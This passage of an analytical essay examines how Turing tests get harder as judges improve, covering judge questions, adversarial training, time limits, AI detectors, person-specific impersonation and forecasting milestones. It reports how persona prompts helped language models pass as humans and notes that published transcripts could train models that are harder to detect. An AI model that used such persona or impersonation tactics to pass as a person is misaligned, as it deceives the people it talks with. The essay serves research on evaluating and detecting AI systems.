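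Larni and colleagues gave the models a text of several hundred words and asked for the characters between two numbered positions. Even the best model was right only 6.75% of the time. But a judge would learn very little from asking this in a chat, because most people would refuse or make a mistake if asked to find characters 812 to 840.

ASCII art seems to have lasted better as a test question. In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) turned random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits into ASCII art and asked models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to read them. The models read none of the strings correctly as text and failed almost completely when given them as images. Gemini 3 Flash's reported score on the images was 0.16%, which doesn't fit a sample of 500, where one success would be 0.2%. The models used default settings and had to reply with the answer alone, so the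 experiment doesn't show what they could do with more time or their own code. Chong knows of no reason why ASCII art should be fundamentally hard for models and expects that training on it would eventually solve the problem.

Even a question that still works in 2026 may be impractical in an actual game. The pictures that Wang and colleagues used had 64 rows of 64 characters. Judges on the San Diego website in 2023 could send at most 300 characters at a time and couldn't paste text, so they would have had no practical way to use one.

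### Whether judges run out of questions

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that judges would always have good questions, because only something that had lived as a human could answer them all as a human would. His paper, *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, starts from the associations that people form without noticing. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". These associations come from years of having a body and living in a particular culture, and nobody could write them all down.

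To detect a machine that has not lived a human life, French suggested that the judge first ask a sample of people to rate invented words and odd comparisons, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal or a pen as a weapon. The judge then puts the same questions to the witnesses and picks the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's. French thought that such a machine would be detected however intelligent it was. He considered this a defect of the test, because he thought it could detect only human intelligence and not intelligence in general.

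French argued that judges couldn't exclude such questions because nobody could separate them from the rest, since unconscious associations affect how people respond to almost everything. I find this convincing, but I am less sure how much a judge could learn from the questions in a short game. The judge compares the average of a sample with the ratings of one person, whose associations may be unusual. Unless most people agree closely, a judge may need dozens or even hundreds of ratings to be confident.

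The computer scientist Peter Turney challenged the claim that the associations could come only from living a human life. In 2001 he answered some of French's questions with a program that searched about 350 million web pages and measured how often words appeared together. The program had no body or childhood, but people write about what they see, eat and fear, so many of their associations show up as statistical patterns in text.

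French came to partly accept this view. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he imagined a record of everything that huge numbers of people had said, read, seen and heard, with software to connect it all. A machine with such data might answer questions he had once thought no computer could. The same year, he gave the example of asking a witness to press their palms together with the middle fingers folded down, then try to separate each of the other pairs of fingers. The ring fingers won't part. A machine can't try this, but it can learn the answer once someone has described the result in print.

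Today's language models learn from far more text than Turney searched, so French's original argument is weaker than it was. Asking current models and a sample of people for the same ratings would be an easy way to test how much of it still holds. French's reconsideration still leaves judges with questions about the individual, because text contains much more information about people in general than about any one person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites 19 studies in which researchers built imitations of individuals from more than 500 of each person's survey answers. The imitations' responses correlated only weakly (0.20) with the real people's. This hardly matters when the judge and the human witness are strangers, because the judge doesn't know what the witness is like.

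A judge who knows the witness can ask about things an impersonator wouldn't know. Wellyanto and colleagues designed a game in which the judge chats with a friend and an impersonator of that friend, then has to tell them apart. Asking what the judge gave the friend for a birthday would immediately reveal which was which. The researchers therefore set a topic for every round, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. In their first study, which used only human players, they disqualified anyone who asked unrelated personal questions.

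They then built a machine to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that person's messages. Judges who knew the person picked the real one over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, the result is consistent both with guessing and with judges being right four times in five. The rules had also excluded the judges' best questions, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would do in an unrestricted game. The machine might be able to answer a question about the birthday present, but ten years of messages could hardly cover everything the two friends had said in person.

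Judges probably won't run out of questions, but how many they have depends on what they share with the witness. Two friends have plenty, and the climbers in the earlier study had some. Strangers who share only a language have the fewest, and most researchers run the test with such strangers.

### When judge and imitator train against each other

Computer scientists have built systems in which a judge and an imitator both learn from every round. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the best-known kind, the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014. One neural network, the generator, produces imitations of real examples such as photographs. Another, the discriminator, receives a mix of real examples and imitations and estimates the chance that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more.

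The discriminator's best strategy follows from the two distributions in the section on how much a question can tell a judge. If half the answers come from people and half from the machine, the probability that a person gave answer a is

D(a) = h(a) / (h(a) + m(a))

where h(a) and m(a) are the shares of people's and the machine's answers that take that form. If the machine learns to give every answer exactly as often as people do, h(a) equals m(a) and D(a) is ½ for every answer. Even a perfect judge can then only guess.

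If both the judge and the machine play ideally, the judge in a three-party test is right 50% of the time. The judge can always get 50% by tossing a coin, so the machine can't push a sensible judge's accuracy any lower. A machine that copies people's answers perfectly holds every judge to 50%. The 50% result depends on a perfect copy being possible. If the machine lacks some ability or information that people have, the judge can stay above 50% for as long as that gap remains.

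Li, Gauci and Gross (2016) called their version of this idea "Turing learning" and used it to work out the rules that a swarm of robots was following. One population of programs imitated the swarm's movements, and another, the classifiers, tried to distinguish real movements from imitations. The researchers rewarded the classifiers for correct verdicts and the imitators for fooling them. After many rounds, the best imitators had recovered the swarm's rules with high accuracy. The researchers had not specified which features of the movement were important, so the classifiers had to discover them, much as a judge has to discover good questions.

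The San Diego results seem likely to change as judges learn. GPT-4.5 with its persona passed 73% of the time, but would have passed only 50% of the time if judges had guessed at random. The judges must have relied on misleading clues, as the Finnish judges did with colloquial language. The researchers had selected the persona for its success with judges at the time, which isn't quite the same as selecting it for resemblance to people. It could become a liability once judges stop making the same mistakes. For example, if judges come to associate terse, lowercase messages with machines, the instructions that worked in 2025 would help expose the model.

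Judges and developers both take time to respond to each other, so judges' accuracy rises when they find a good question and falls when developers adapt the machine to it. In the earlier example, a question about obscure facts made judges 92% accurate until developers changed the machine, which cut accuracy to 58%. Suppose that judges then need three months to find another question as good, and developers need nine months to deal with it. Accuracy over the whole cycle averages about 84%. If judges need nine months and developers three, it averages about 67%. How hard the test looks for machines therefore depends on who reacts faster, even when the questions and fixes are equally good.

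Neither developers nor judges always adapt faster. Developers can rewrite a prompt in minutes but may need months to give a model a new ability. Judges can share a good question in an afternoon, but they usually do so in public, where developers can read it too. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe AI identity, lists online forum threads on the subject, including one that asks what question would show whether a chat partner is human. The 557 pairs of conversation transcripts in *Inverse Turing Bench* could likewise help train either a better judge or a better imitator.

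If developers don't update a machine, the questions that expose it keep working. Its pass rate can therefore fall for years as judges find more of these questions, even while the newest machines do as well as ever.

### When people fail the questions too

A question also works only if the human witness's answer seems human, and real people often fail to convince judges. Judges in the 2023 San Diego test mistook about a third of the human witnesses for machines. In a larger online game that Jannai and colleagues ran the same year, with over 1.5 million players and two-minute conversations, players misjudged 27% of their human partners, according to figures cited by Jones and Bergen. In 2025, judges chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the human witness in nearly three games in four.

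Human witnesses' mistakes limit how demanding a judge's questions can be. If a judge switches from a question that 95% of people and 60% of machines answer well to one that 50% of people and 20% of machines answer well, machines fail twice as often. But the gap between people and machines shrinks from 35 to 30 percentage points, so the judge's accuracy falls slightly.

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, are Turing tests in which the judge is a computer. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Early versions asked visitors to read distorted letters. As programs learned to read them, designers distorted the letters further, and people began to struggle too. In 2010 Elie Bursztein and colleagues collected answers to more than 318,000 CAPTCHAs from 21 widely used schemes. When three people looked at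 the same image, all three gave the same answer only 71% of the time, and for audio CAPTCHAs the figure was 31%.

CAPTCHAs are an extreme case because a program can attempt the same kind of puzzle millions of times. Chong argues that if people can label examples of a task in large numbers, developers can train a model to do it. A judge in a conversation can change the subject, which is harder to prepare for. In both cases, though, questions that are harder for machines can also be harder for people, and researchers who look for new questions don't always measure this. Chong found that Gemini 3 Flash answered 75% of spoken questions correctly in clean audio and 48% when other voices overlapped. He had no figures for people, who also find overlapping voices difficult, especially in a foreign language, so we can't tell whether the noise made the questions better or worse at separating people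 from machines.

Yoo Yeon Sung and colleagues (2025) developed AdvScore, a measure that accounts for both human and model performance, and applied it to quiz questions that people had written to be easy for humans and hard for language models. The method uses right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of every person and model and the difficulty of every question. A set of questions scores well if people are much more likely than models to answer correctly. It scores lower if skilled people disagree about the answer, which suggests that the question is merely unclear. Using 9,347 human responses and ten models, the researchers tracked the questions from 2020 to 2024 and found that they became less effective as the models improved.

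Conversation may remain a useful test for longer than a fixed set of quiz questions, because a judge's questions often have no right answer and a judge can replace one that has stopped working. But the comparison with quizzes suggests that last year's best questions need to be tested on people and current machines before new judges use them.

Human witnesses can adapt too. The writer Brian Christian was a human witness at the 2009 Loebner Prize, where he tried to be as convincing as possible and won the award for the "most human human". In his 2011 book of that name, he predicted that the year to watch would be the one after computers first passed the test, when people would have learned from their defeat and would come back "More human than ever". Jones and Bergen quote this passage in their 2025 study.

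Christian's idea has some support in their data, since undergraduates did better than Prolific workers and may have benefited from shared knowledge of the campus. A witness who mentions the queue at the campus café gives a fellow student something to check. Just trying to sound relaxed is less useful, because a model can do that too. But developers also get a year to prepare for the rematch. Testing whether people had improved would require running the 2025 version of GPT-4.5 again with the same persona, against judges and witnesses who knew how it had won.

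## How the rules of a test set its difficulty

A judge who knows a good question can use it only if the rules allow it and give enough time to ask it. Turing mentioned five minutes of questioning by an average interrogator. Jones and Bergen point out that he did not specify how much the participants should know about one another or what should motivate them. Organisers have settled these points differently, so the same machine can get different results from judges who are equally knowledgeable about machines.

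### More time to ask

Extra time should help a judge who is looking for a weak but valid clue, because each further answer is another chance to notice it. But if the judge takes a clue to mean the opposite of what it does, as the Finnish judges did with colloquial language, extra time should hurt, because more evidence makes the judge more consistently wrong.

Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version of their three-party test with 205 Prolific workers. Nobody could end a game early, and the median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona prompt.

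| Machine witness | Pass rate after 5 minutes, Prolific workers | Pass rate after 15 minutes, Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% (147 games) | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% (150 games) |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 65% (139 games) | 56% (151 games) |
| ELIZA | 27% (73 games) | 17% (95 games) |

GPT-5 won 89 of its 150 games (59%), with a 95% interval of about 51% to 67% if the games were independent. It passed, but its win rate was only marginally above chance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.05). The gap between this rate and GPT-4.5's 76% doesn't measure the effect of time, because the model changed too.

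LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison, since both played under both time limits. Their pass rates were 9 and 11 points lower in the longer games. Either drop alone could be due to chance, but together they suggest a drop of about 10 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 18. The true interval is somewhat wider because each judge played several games. The longer games also took place some months after the short ones, with new judges. If Prolific workers had learned more about chatbots in the meantime, that would also have lowered the pass rates, so the 10 points may combine the effects of the longer time limit and public learning.

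If a longer game only gave judges more of the same evidence, and their impression of a witness averaged over independent messages, going from 8 messages to 22 would multiply their sensitivity by √(22/8), or about 1.7. This rough calculation predicts a pass rate of 16% for ELIZA, close to the actual 17%. For LLaMa-3.1, which Prolific workers had preferred to real people in the short games, it predicts a rise to about 73%, but the pass rate fell to 56%. So judges did not simply become surer of the same mistaken impression. Perhaps the longer game gave them time to try something else, or the persona became less convincing, although chance could explain part of the difference.

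How long judges choose to talk is a poor guide to how extra time affects their accuracy. In the five-minute games, where judges could stop early, they were more accurate in longer conversations with LLaMa-3.1 but less accurate in longer conversations with ELIZA. The ELIZA result probably arose because judges who saw through it immediately ended the game, while puzzled judges kept going. In the 15-minute games, the number of messages had no detectable effect on accuracy against any machine.

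Players had two minutes in the online game that Jannai and colleagues ran in 2023. Wellyanto and colleagues report that these players were 68% accurate, compared with about 60% for judges in the five-minute two-party test of 2024. The machines and players were different, so this doesn't show that having less time makes judges more accurate. But how judges use their time may matter more than a few minutes' difference. The Finnish judges had no time limit, and half of them asked five questions or fewer.

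### One witness or two

A three-party test should be harder for the machine because the judge can compare it with a real person. The best measurement of this effect comes from GPTZero, a commercial tool that estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. *Inverse Turing Bench* tested it on transcripts from the 2025 San Diego test. GPTZero was right 77% of the time when it labeled each conversation separately, and 89% of the time when it saw both conversations from a game and picked the one that seemed more human.

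The tool and the texts were the same in both cases, so GPTZero's 12-point gain came only from being able to compare two conversations. If scores are normally distributed, a judge who is right 77% of the time on single conversations should be right about 86% of the time on pairs, so the gain is roughly what theory predicts.

Weaker judges gain less from comparing a person with a machine. In the 2024 two-party test, judges accepted GPT-4 as human in 54% of games and real people in 67%. By the same reasoning, those judges would have picked the real person about 60% of the time in a three-party test.

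Judges did much better than that in two stricter tests, one by Temtsin and colleagues (2025) and one by Restrepo Echavarría (2025). Both were three-party tests of older language models, and judges detected the machine more than 90% of the time, according to Jones and Bergen. Temtsin and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could. They set no time limit and also ran his game with a man and a woman as a benchmark.

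The machines tested under the strict rules were also less convincing, so the rules may not explain the whole gap between 60% and 90%. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, yet judges in San Diego identified it 79% of the time in five minutes when it had no persona. A weak prompt could therefore explain most of the gap. Unlimited time and the other rules might have added 10 or 15 points, in line with the fall between the 5-minute and 15-minute games. This estimate assumes that the older models had no persona as good as the San Diego one. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run one model with one prompt under both sets of rules.

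Some of Turing's instructions may make the test easier for the machine. On one reading of his paper, the man and the machine should both pretend to be women. Jones and Bergen expect this would make the judge's task harder, because both witnesses would be lying. In most modern tests, the human witness only has to be honest.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a test with several people and several AIs, and criticizes tests that use two separate chats for leaving out how people behave in a group. A judge in a group could watch the witnesses react to each other, but would have less time to question each one. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

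### Expert judges, payment and feedback

Expert judges should lower the pass rate, but the San Diego researchers have never recruited any on purpose. Jones and Bergen suggest trying specialists in AI or psychology to find out whether anybody can reliably tell people from machines in a live test. So far, the evidence on expertise comes from differences among lay judges.

The largest such difference comes from speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine voice assistants, and to each other, usually for less than a minute. They had 397 players of an online game listen and decide whether the second speaker was human. Players most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those least familiar. Li and colleagues conclude from this that Turing tests may become harder to pass as the public gets used to AI.

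This is the simplest form of the claim that judges learn, but the data come from only one point in time. Younger players also did better, so familiarity may partly reflect age or good hearing. The voice assistants were also easy to catch, with none passing in more than 31% of trials. The main clues were a mechanical rhythm, missing "ums" and excessive enthusiasm, which someone who talks to voice assistants every day would know well. A text persona can hide a chatbot's equivalent habits, which may be why familiarity made no consistent difference in the San Diego tests after 2023.

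*Identity from the Outside* (2026) takes the 2023 result, in which experienced judges did better, as a hint that a machine seems less human as judges gain more ways to probe it. This reading is reasonable, although much of the judges' apparent improvement in 2023 came from easier opponents.

Nobody seems to have properly tested another rule, paying judges for accuracy. Payment should discourage judges from filling five minutes with small talk, but they would still need to know a good question to ask. It might also make judges who trust a misleading clue follow it more diligently. Jones and Bergen list incentives among the things they would like to vary. The players in the speech study competed for points on a public leaderboard, but the study had no comparison group without points.

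Organisers can also pay the human witness to be convincing. In the Personal Imitation Game, a test by Wellyanto and colleagues, an impersonator posed as somebody the judge knew. The judge and the real person each earned $5 if the judge was right, and the impersonator earned $10 if the judge was wrong. Paying human witnesses for being recognised gives them a reason to volunteer something only a person would know, which could lower a machine's pass rate even if the judge made no extra effort.

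There is better evidence that feedback makes a test harder, since it seems to add five to ten points to a lay judge's accuracy against the same machine. Withholding feedback until the end, as the San Diego researchers did in 2025, and recruiting new judges each time are sensible ways to keep the judges' skill constant, but they are bad ways to find out how well a machine can withstand skilled questioning.

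### What published transcripts can teach

Organisers can also let judges learn from games they didn't play. Jones and Bergen published anonymised transcripts of all the conversations in their study, so a future judge could read hundreds of games before playing one.

*Inverse Turing Bench* gives a rough estimate of how much such reading could help. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model from before the chatbot era, on labelled pairs of conversations and tested it on new pairs. It picked the human conversation 78% of the time, while the original judges had been right in 55% of the same games. A simpler program that used only the witnesses' word frequencies did no better than guessing. The transcripts therefore contained patterns that a learner could pick up from about 500 examples, but a list of suspicious words would not have been enough to identify the human.

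A person might learn faster or slower than DistilBERT. The result also depends on judges facing the same opponents again. The training and test conversations used the same few machines, two of them with the same persona, so DistilBERT may have learned to recognise an introverted student who likes internet culture. Regular players on the 2023 website could have acquired the same limited skill.

Developers can also read the transcripts, and the researchers acknowledge that somebody could use the dataset to train models that are harder to detect. An organiser who wants to help only the judges would have to share transcripts with them and keep developers from seeing them before the test.

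### Judges who know the witness

When the published results are added up, undergraduates in the 2025 San Diego test picked the human in 61% of their games and Prolific workers in 47%. UC San Diego suggests that the students did better because they could ask about campus life. The types of question they asked don't seem to be the main reason. Undergraduates asked more about logic and maths, while Prolific workers asked more about emotions or tried to get witnesses to say something taboo, but Jones and Bergen found that undergraduates were more accurate with all but one type of question.

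Age may have played a part. The persona prompt described a 19-year-old, while the undergraduates were 21 on average and the Prolific workers 39. Students presumably know how other students write, so they could notice a slightly wrong imitation. Many of the Prolific workers may have had only a vague idea of how someone half their age would sound.

Participants in the Personal Imitation Game share much more background. For the first part, Wellyanto and colleagues recruited ten groups of three students who knew each other well. Each student took a turn as the judge, the real person (the "target") and the impersonator. All three discussed a set topic in one chat room under false names for up to ten minutes, and the judge knew whose identity was in question.

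Judges picked the right friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 73%. They may have struggled because the impersonator was a friend too, and shared background helps a judge only if the impersonator lacks it. Someone who knows that the target writes without capital letters, for example, can copy the habit as easily as the judge can look for it. In the group with the closest friendships, the judge was wrong every time, while in two other close groups the judge was always right. With only three rounds per group, these results may be due to chance, but closeness could plausibly help either the judge or the impersonator.

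The second part used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to impersonate the lead researcher. For each reply, the system searched his old messages for the 50 passages most relevant to the conversation. It gave these to the model along with a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were 20 of his friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years.

In ten rounds, the researcher didn't play, and the judge had to choose between the machine and another friend pretending to be him. Judges chose the machine seven times. In the 20 rounds where the machine played against the researcher himself, judges chose him 13 times. At face value, the machine imitated him better than his friends could, but not as well as he could play himself. That order is plausible, but it isn't established, because neither result differs significantly from chance.

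Besides the ban on unrelated personal questions, other conditions made the game easier for the machine. The researcher had to keep up two conversations at once. The judges also didn't know that a machine was playing, so they had no reason to use what they knew about chatbots. When the researchers asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected an AI.

Some judges still noticed things that a stranger would have missed. One said that the real man would have pushed back when a friend called him incompetent. Another recognised him because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The machine had seen the same remark in the chat but didn't follow up on it.

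The *Individual Turing Test*, which Wellyanto and colleagues cite, compares friends and strangers more directly. Acquaintances of a volunteer ranked possible replies by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Current methods of imitation failed against acquaintances but did far better against strangers, which supports the expectation that people who know the person being imitated are harder to fool. But imitating a particular person is harder than passing Turing's test, which only requires a machine to pass for a human.

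### Machines as judges

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo proposed in 2020 that machines should eventually replace people as judges and improve as testing proceeds. The test would then get harder by design. A machine judge can store every game, and organisers can give every contestant an identical copy of the judge.

Early results with ready-made AI judges look discouraging. Li and colleagues gave nine AI models the same kind of recordings as their human players. The models were right 45% of the time on average, and people 73%. Two-thirds of the recordings contained a machine voice, which lowered the models' score because they tended to label recordings as human. They correctly identified 62% of the human recordings and about 36% of the machine ones. If both kinds count equally, the average is 49%, which is close to guessing. In an extreme case, OpenAI's audio version of GPT-4o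 labelled as human 96% of the real conversations and more than 99% of those the researchers had produced with speech-synthesis software.

GPT-5's success at judging written answers in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues doesn't contradict this. GPT-5 always chose between one human and one machine answer, so a bias toward answering "human" could not lower its accuracy. The audio models had to judge each recording separately and detect subtle differences in rhythm and tone. They were also older or smaller models, and GPT-4 had been a poor judge of written answers too.

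Training raised the accuracy of one of the nine models, Qwen2.5-Omni, from 42% to 96%. Using about 1,000 labelled recordings, Li and colleagues first taught it to predict how people would rate a speaker on 18 features, such as intonation, emotion and flattery, and then to decide from those ratings whether the speaker was human. The same model trained in a more standard way reached only 57%. The improved model listens to a finished conversation without asking questions, so it learned to interpret clues but not to search for them. Its accuracy against newer voice assistants is unknown.

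*Inverse Turing Bench* comes closer to an ordinary Turing test, because its machine judges read conversations in which language models were trying to pass as people. Every judge sees the same transcripts, so the machines, the human witnesses and the questions stay fixed. Newer judges were generally better. GPT-3.5 picked the human in 40% of pairs, GPT-4 in 48%, GPT-5.1 in up to 68% and GPT-5.5 in up to 76%, so the machines' pass rate fell from 60% to as low as 24%. This fits the idea that a test gets harder as its judges improve, although these judges were language models and never chose a question.

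Part of the improvement may come from familiarity. The best judges were models released after the machines they judged, so they may have seen those machines' writing during training, much as some people have read a lot of ChatGPT's prose. It is an open question whether they would do as well against machines of their own generation.

The persona prompt also remained effective against most judges.

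| Judge | All pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The two language models were 25 to 27 points better than people when the machine had no persona, and 18 to 19 points better when it had one. The persona lowered each model's score by about 36 points and people's by 29. GPT-5's task in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues resembled the easier condition, without a persona, since no machine there was posing as a person.

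GPTZero was the exception, with similar accuracy whether or not the machine had a persona. It relies on how predictable the words are to a language model, and a machine posing as a student can still write predictable words. But it identified ELIZA only 59% of the time, because it is designed to detect language models and ELIZA's replies are nothing like theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

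If human judges could use the AI detector GPTZero during a game and always followed its choice, their accuracy on these conversations would rise from 55% to 89%, and the machines' pass rate would fall from 45% to 11%. Practice and extra time seem to produce much smaller changes. The organiser of an online test can't easily see whether a judge has a detector open in another window, so detector use could change some results without the organiser knowing.

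The advantage might not last, because nobody had designed the San Diego machines to fool GPTZero. A developer can try thousands of replies on a commercial detector before the test starts, while doing the same with human judges takes years. Letting judges use a detector also changes what the result means. On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, a machine is intelligent if it appears so to an average person, and a word-prediction tool doesn't measure that.

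### The Loebner Prize, 1991 to 2019

The Loebner Prize changed its rules too often to show clearly whether judges got better over time. It should otherwise be the best evidence on this question, because it ran for almost three decades, longer than any other repeated Turing test.

At the first contest in Boston, each program had one topic. The winning entrant chose "whimsical conversation" for PC Therapist, a topic that excused almost any irrelevant reply. The organisers told the judges to talk naturally and not use tricks, so the contest was not an adversarial test in the sense used here. Five of the ten judges took PC Therapist for a person.

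By 2008, when the contest took place at the University of Reading, judges could raise any subject and had five minutes to compare a program with a person side by side. The winner, Elbot, fooled 3 of 12 judges, or 25%, down from 50% in 1991. The free choice of subject and the direct comparison would each have lowered the pass rate on its own, so the fall doesn't show that judges had become harder to fool, even though programs had presumably improved. With so few judges, the 95% intervals also overlap widely, from 24% to 76% in 1991 and from 9% to 53% in 2008.

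Later years are also hard to compare. Some contests had only four judges, so a single verdict changed the result by 25 percentage points. The panels varied in composition and included journalists, academics, and people with no connection to computing. A public vote replaced the panel at the last contest, in 2019.

The chatbot Mitsuku won five times between 2013 and 2019, but it was not a fixed machine, because its developer, Steve Worswick, kept improving it between contests. If the organisers had entered an unchanged copy of PC Therapist every year and let it talk about anything, changes in its score would have shown how judges changed while the prize was running.

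## Using a test with improving judges as a milestone

Forecasters of machine intelligence need an event that everyone will recognise when it happens, and several have chosen an adversarial Turing test. Whoever writes the terms has to decide who the judges are, how long they may ask questions and how often a machine may try. These choices also determine how the milestone changes if judges get better.

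### The terms of the main milestones

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), $20,000 is at stake. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person.

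The rules are in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member picks three judges and three human witnesses who are strangers to the judges. Each judge interviews the computer and all three people by text for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The judges then label each witness as human or machine and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must fool at least two of the three judges, and its median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people.

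The first condition is fairly lenient. If each judge spots the computer half the time, twice the rate of guessing, the computer will still fool at least two of the three judges in half of all trials. The ranking condition is stricter. Even a perfect imitation of a person would finish in the top two only about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour, so it could easily fail a single trial.

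The committee decides how much the judges should know about AI, but the rules require the judges to be humans whose intelligence is not enhanced by machines, even external ones. This presumably bars them from consulting an AI detector. That could matter a great deal, because GPTZero was far more accurate than the original judges on the San Diego transcripts.

Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, sets stricter requirements for judges in its question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). A "long" test has at least two hours of conversation. In an "informed" test, all the judges and human witnesses have an expert understanding of contemporary AI and the ways it fails. In an "adversarial" test, the judges do their best to unmask the machine, and the human witnesses do their best to show that they are human.

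The pass mark is low for such a demanding panel. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, the machine passes if at least half the judges name a human as the impostor. It can therefore pass even if the other half correctly identify it, which is three times the one-in-six rate expected from guessing.

Metaculus also asks when the first general AI system will appear. Its criteria, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, include a two-hour adversarial test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The organisers must tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human witnesses, but the judges need no special expertise. Sending images would help the judges, because they could ask picture questions that were impractical on the San Diego website.

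| | Kurzweil-Kapor bet | Long, informed, adversarial test | Test for the first general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three people of the committee's choice | Experts on contemporary AI | No expertise required |
| Length | Two hours with each witness | At least two hours | Two hours |
| Pass mark | Fool two of three judges and match two of three people in the ranking | Half the judges rate the AI above at least 20% of the people | No fixed share of judges |
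| Successes needed | No rule for combining trials | One | One |

Because the informed test requires judges to understand "contemporary" systems, a judge in 2030 will need to understand the systems of 2030, so the required knowledge will change even if the wording doesn't. That makes the test harder for new machines, but not necessarily for a machine from 2026, because later experts may never have seen its particular faults. Under the other two sets of terms, the standard changes only if the available judges or the organisers' choice of judges changes.

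### What forecasters expect

The table gives the median forecast on Metaculus at different times and the range that contains the middle half of the forecasts. Half the forecasts fall before the median date and half after. A "weakly general" system has to pass an easier set of tests, including a Turing test of the kind required for the Loebner Prize's silver medal.

| Milestone | Copy | Median | Middle half |
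|---|---|---|---|
| Long, informed, adversarial test | Metaculus, February 2025 | 4 December 2028 | May 2026 to August 2033 |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | Metaculus, October 2025 | 10 May 2029 | November 2026 to October 2033 |
| First weakly general AI | Metaculus, June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| First weakly general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
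| First general AI | Metaculus, February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| First general AI | Longterm Wiki, February 2026 | April 2033 | Not shown |
| First general AI | Metaculus, June 2026 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 |
| First general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The median forecast for the long test moved back by five months between February and October 2025, even though GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test during that time. Perhaps forecasters expected well-informed judges to keep up with the machines. But only 175 people had answered by October, four more than in February, so a few changes of mind could have moved the median. It was still 10 May 2029 in November 2025, but that figure is too old to show what forecasters think in late 2026, since forecasts for general AI moved forward by more than two years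 between June and October 2026.

Those forecasts also depend on much more than conversation. The same system must assemble a complicated model car and average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields. A change in the median forecast could therefore reflect progress in robotics rather than any change in the judges.

Forecasts of the bet are more directly relevant, but they disagree widely. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave an 85% chance of a yes to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A month later, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, listed two markets on the same outcome at 52% and 55%. The forecasters may have disagreed about the machines, the judges or whether anybody would organise the test properly, but the probabilities alone don't show which.

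As of October 2026, no test seems to have met any of these sets of terms. The 15-minute games in San Diego were much too short. The Finnish games lasted up to 100 minutes, but the organisers had not selected the judges for expertise in AI, and most judges asked only a few questions. In 2014, after the publicity about Eugene Goostman, Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. Whether a claim is dubious depends largely on the terms, so he and Kapor were wise to write theirs down in advance.

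A milestone can also fail because nobody runs the test any more. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened two years after the last Loebner contest. Five people made forecasts, and the question resolved as ambiguous about a month after opening. The weakly general question avoids this problem by allowing an equivalent test, but somebody has to decide what counts as equivalent.

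With only a few judges, chance can affect whether a program passes. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, each of four judges in the 2018 final had 25 minutes with one program and one person, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post notes that even a perfect machine would sometimes lose by chance. If every judge had to guess, it would fool fewer than two of the four in 31% of finals. An equivalent test with 100 judges would be fairer, and a weak machine would be much less likely to win by luck.

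### When machines and judges both improve

Suppose that a machine trails the judges by 6 units of skill and that its successors gain 3 units a year. Against judges who never improve, machines will pass in 2 years. If the judges gain 1 unit a year, the gap closes by only 2 units a year and machines pass in 3 years. They need 6 years if the judges gain 2, and they never pass if the judges gain 3. In general,

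years until a pass = current gap / (machines' yearly gain − judges' yearly gain)

A forecaster who knows exactly how fast machines will improve can still be badly wrong about when they will pass the test, because the date also depends on how fast judges improve. If the judges' yearly gain is 1 and the forecaster assumes it is 2, the forecast will be off by three years. A small mistake matters more the closer the judges' rate of improvement is to the machines' rate.

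A one-off improvement in the judges delays a pass but doesn't prevent it. If an organiser gives the judges a list of good questions worth 3 units, the gap grows from 6 to 9, and machines that gain 3 units a year take 3 years to pass instead of 2. To delay a pass indefinitely, judges would have to keep finding new questions at least as fast as developers deal with the old ones.

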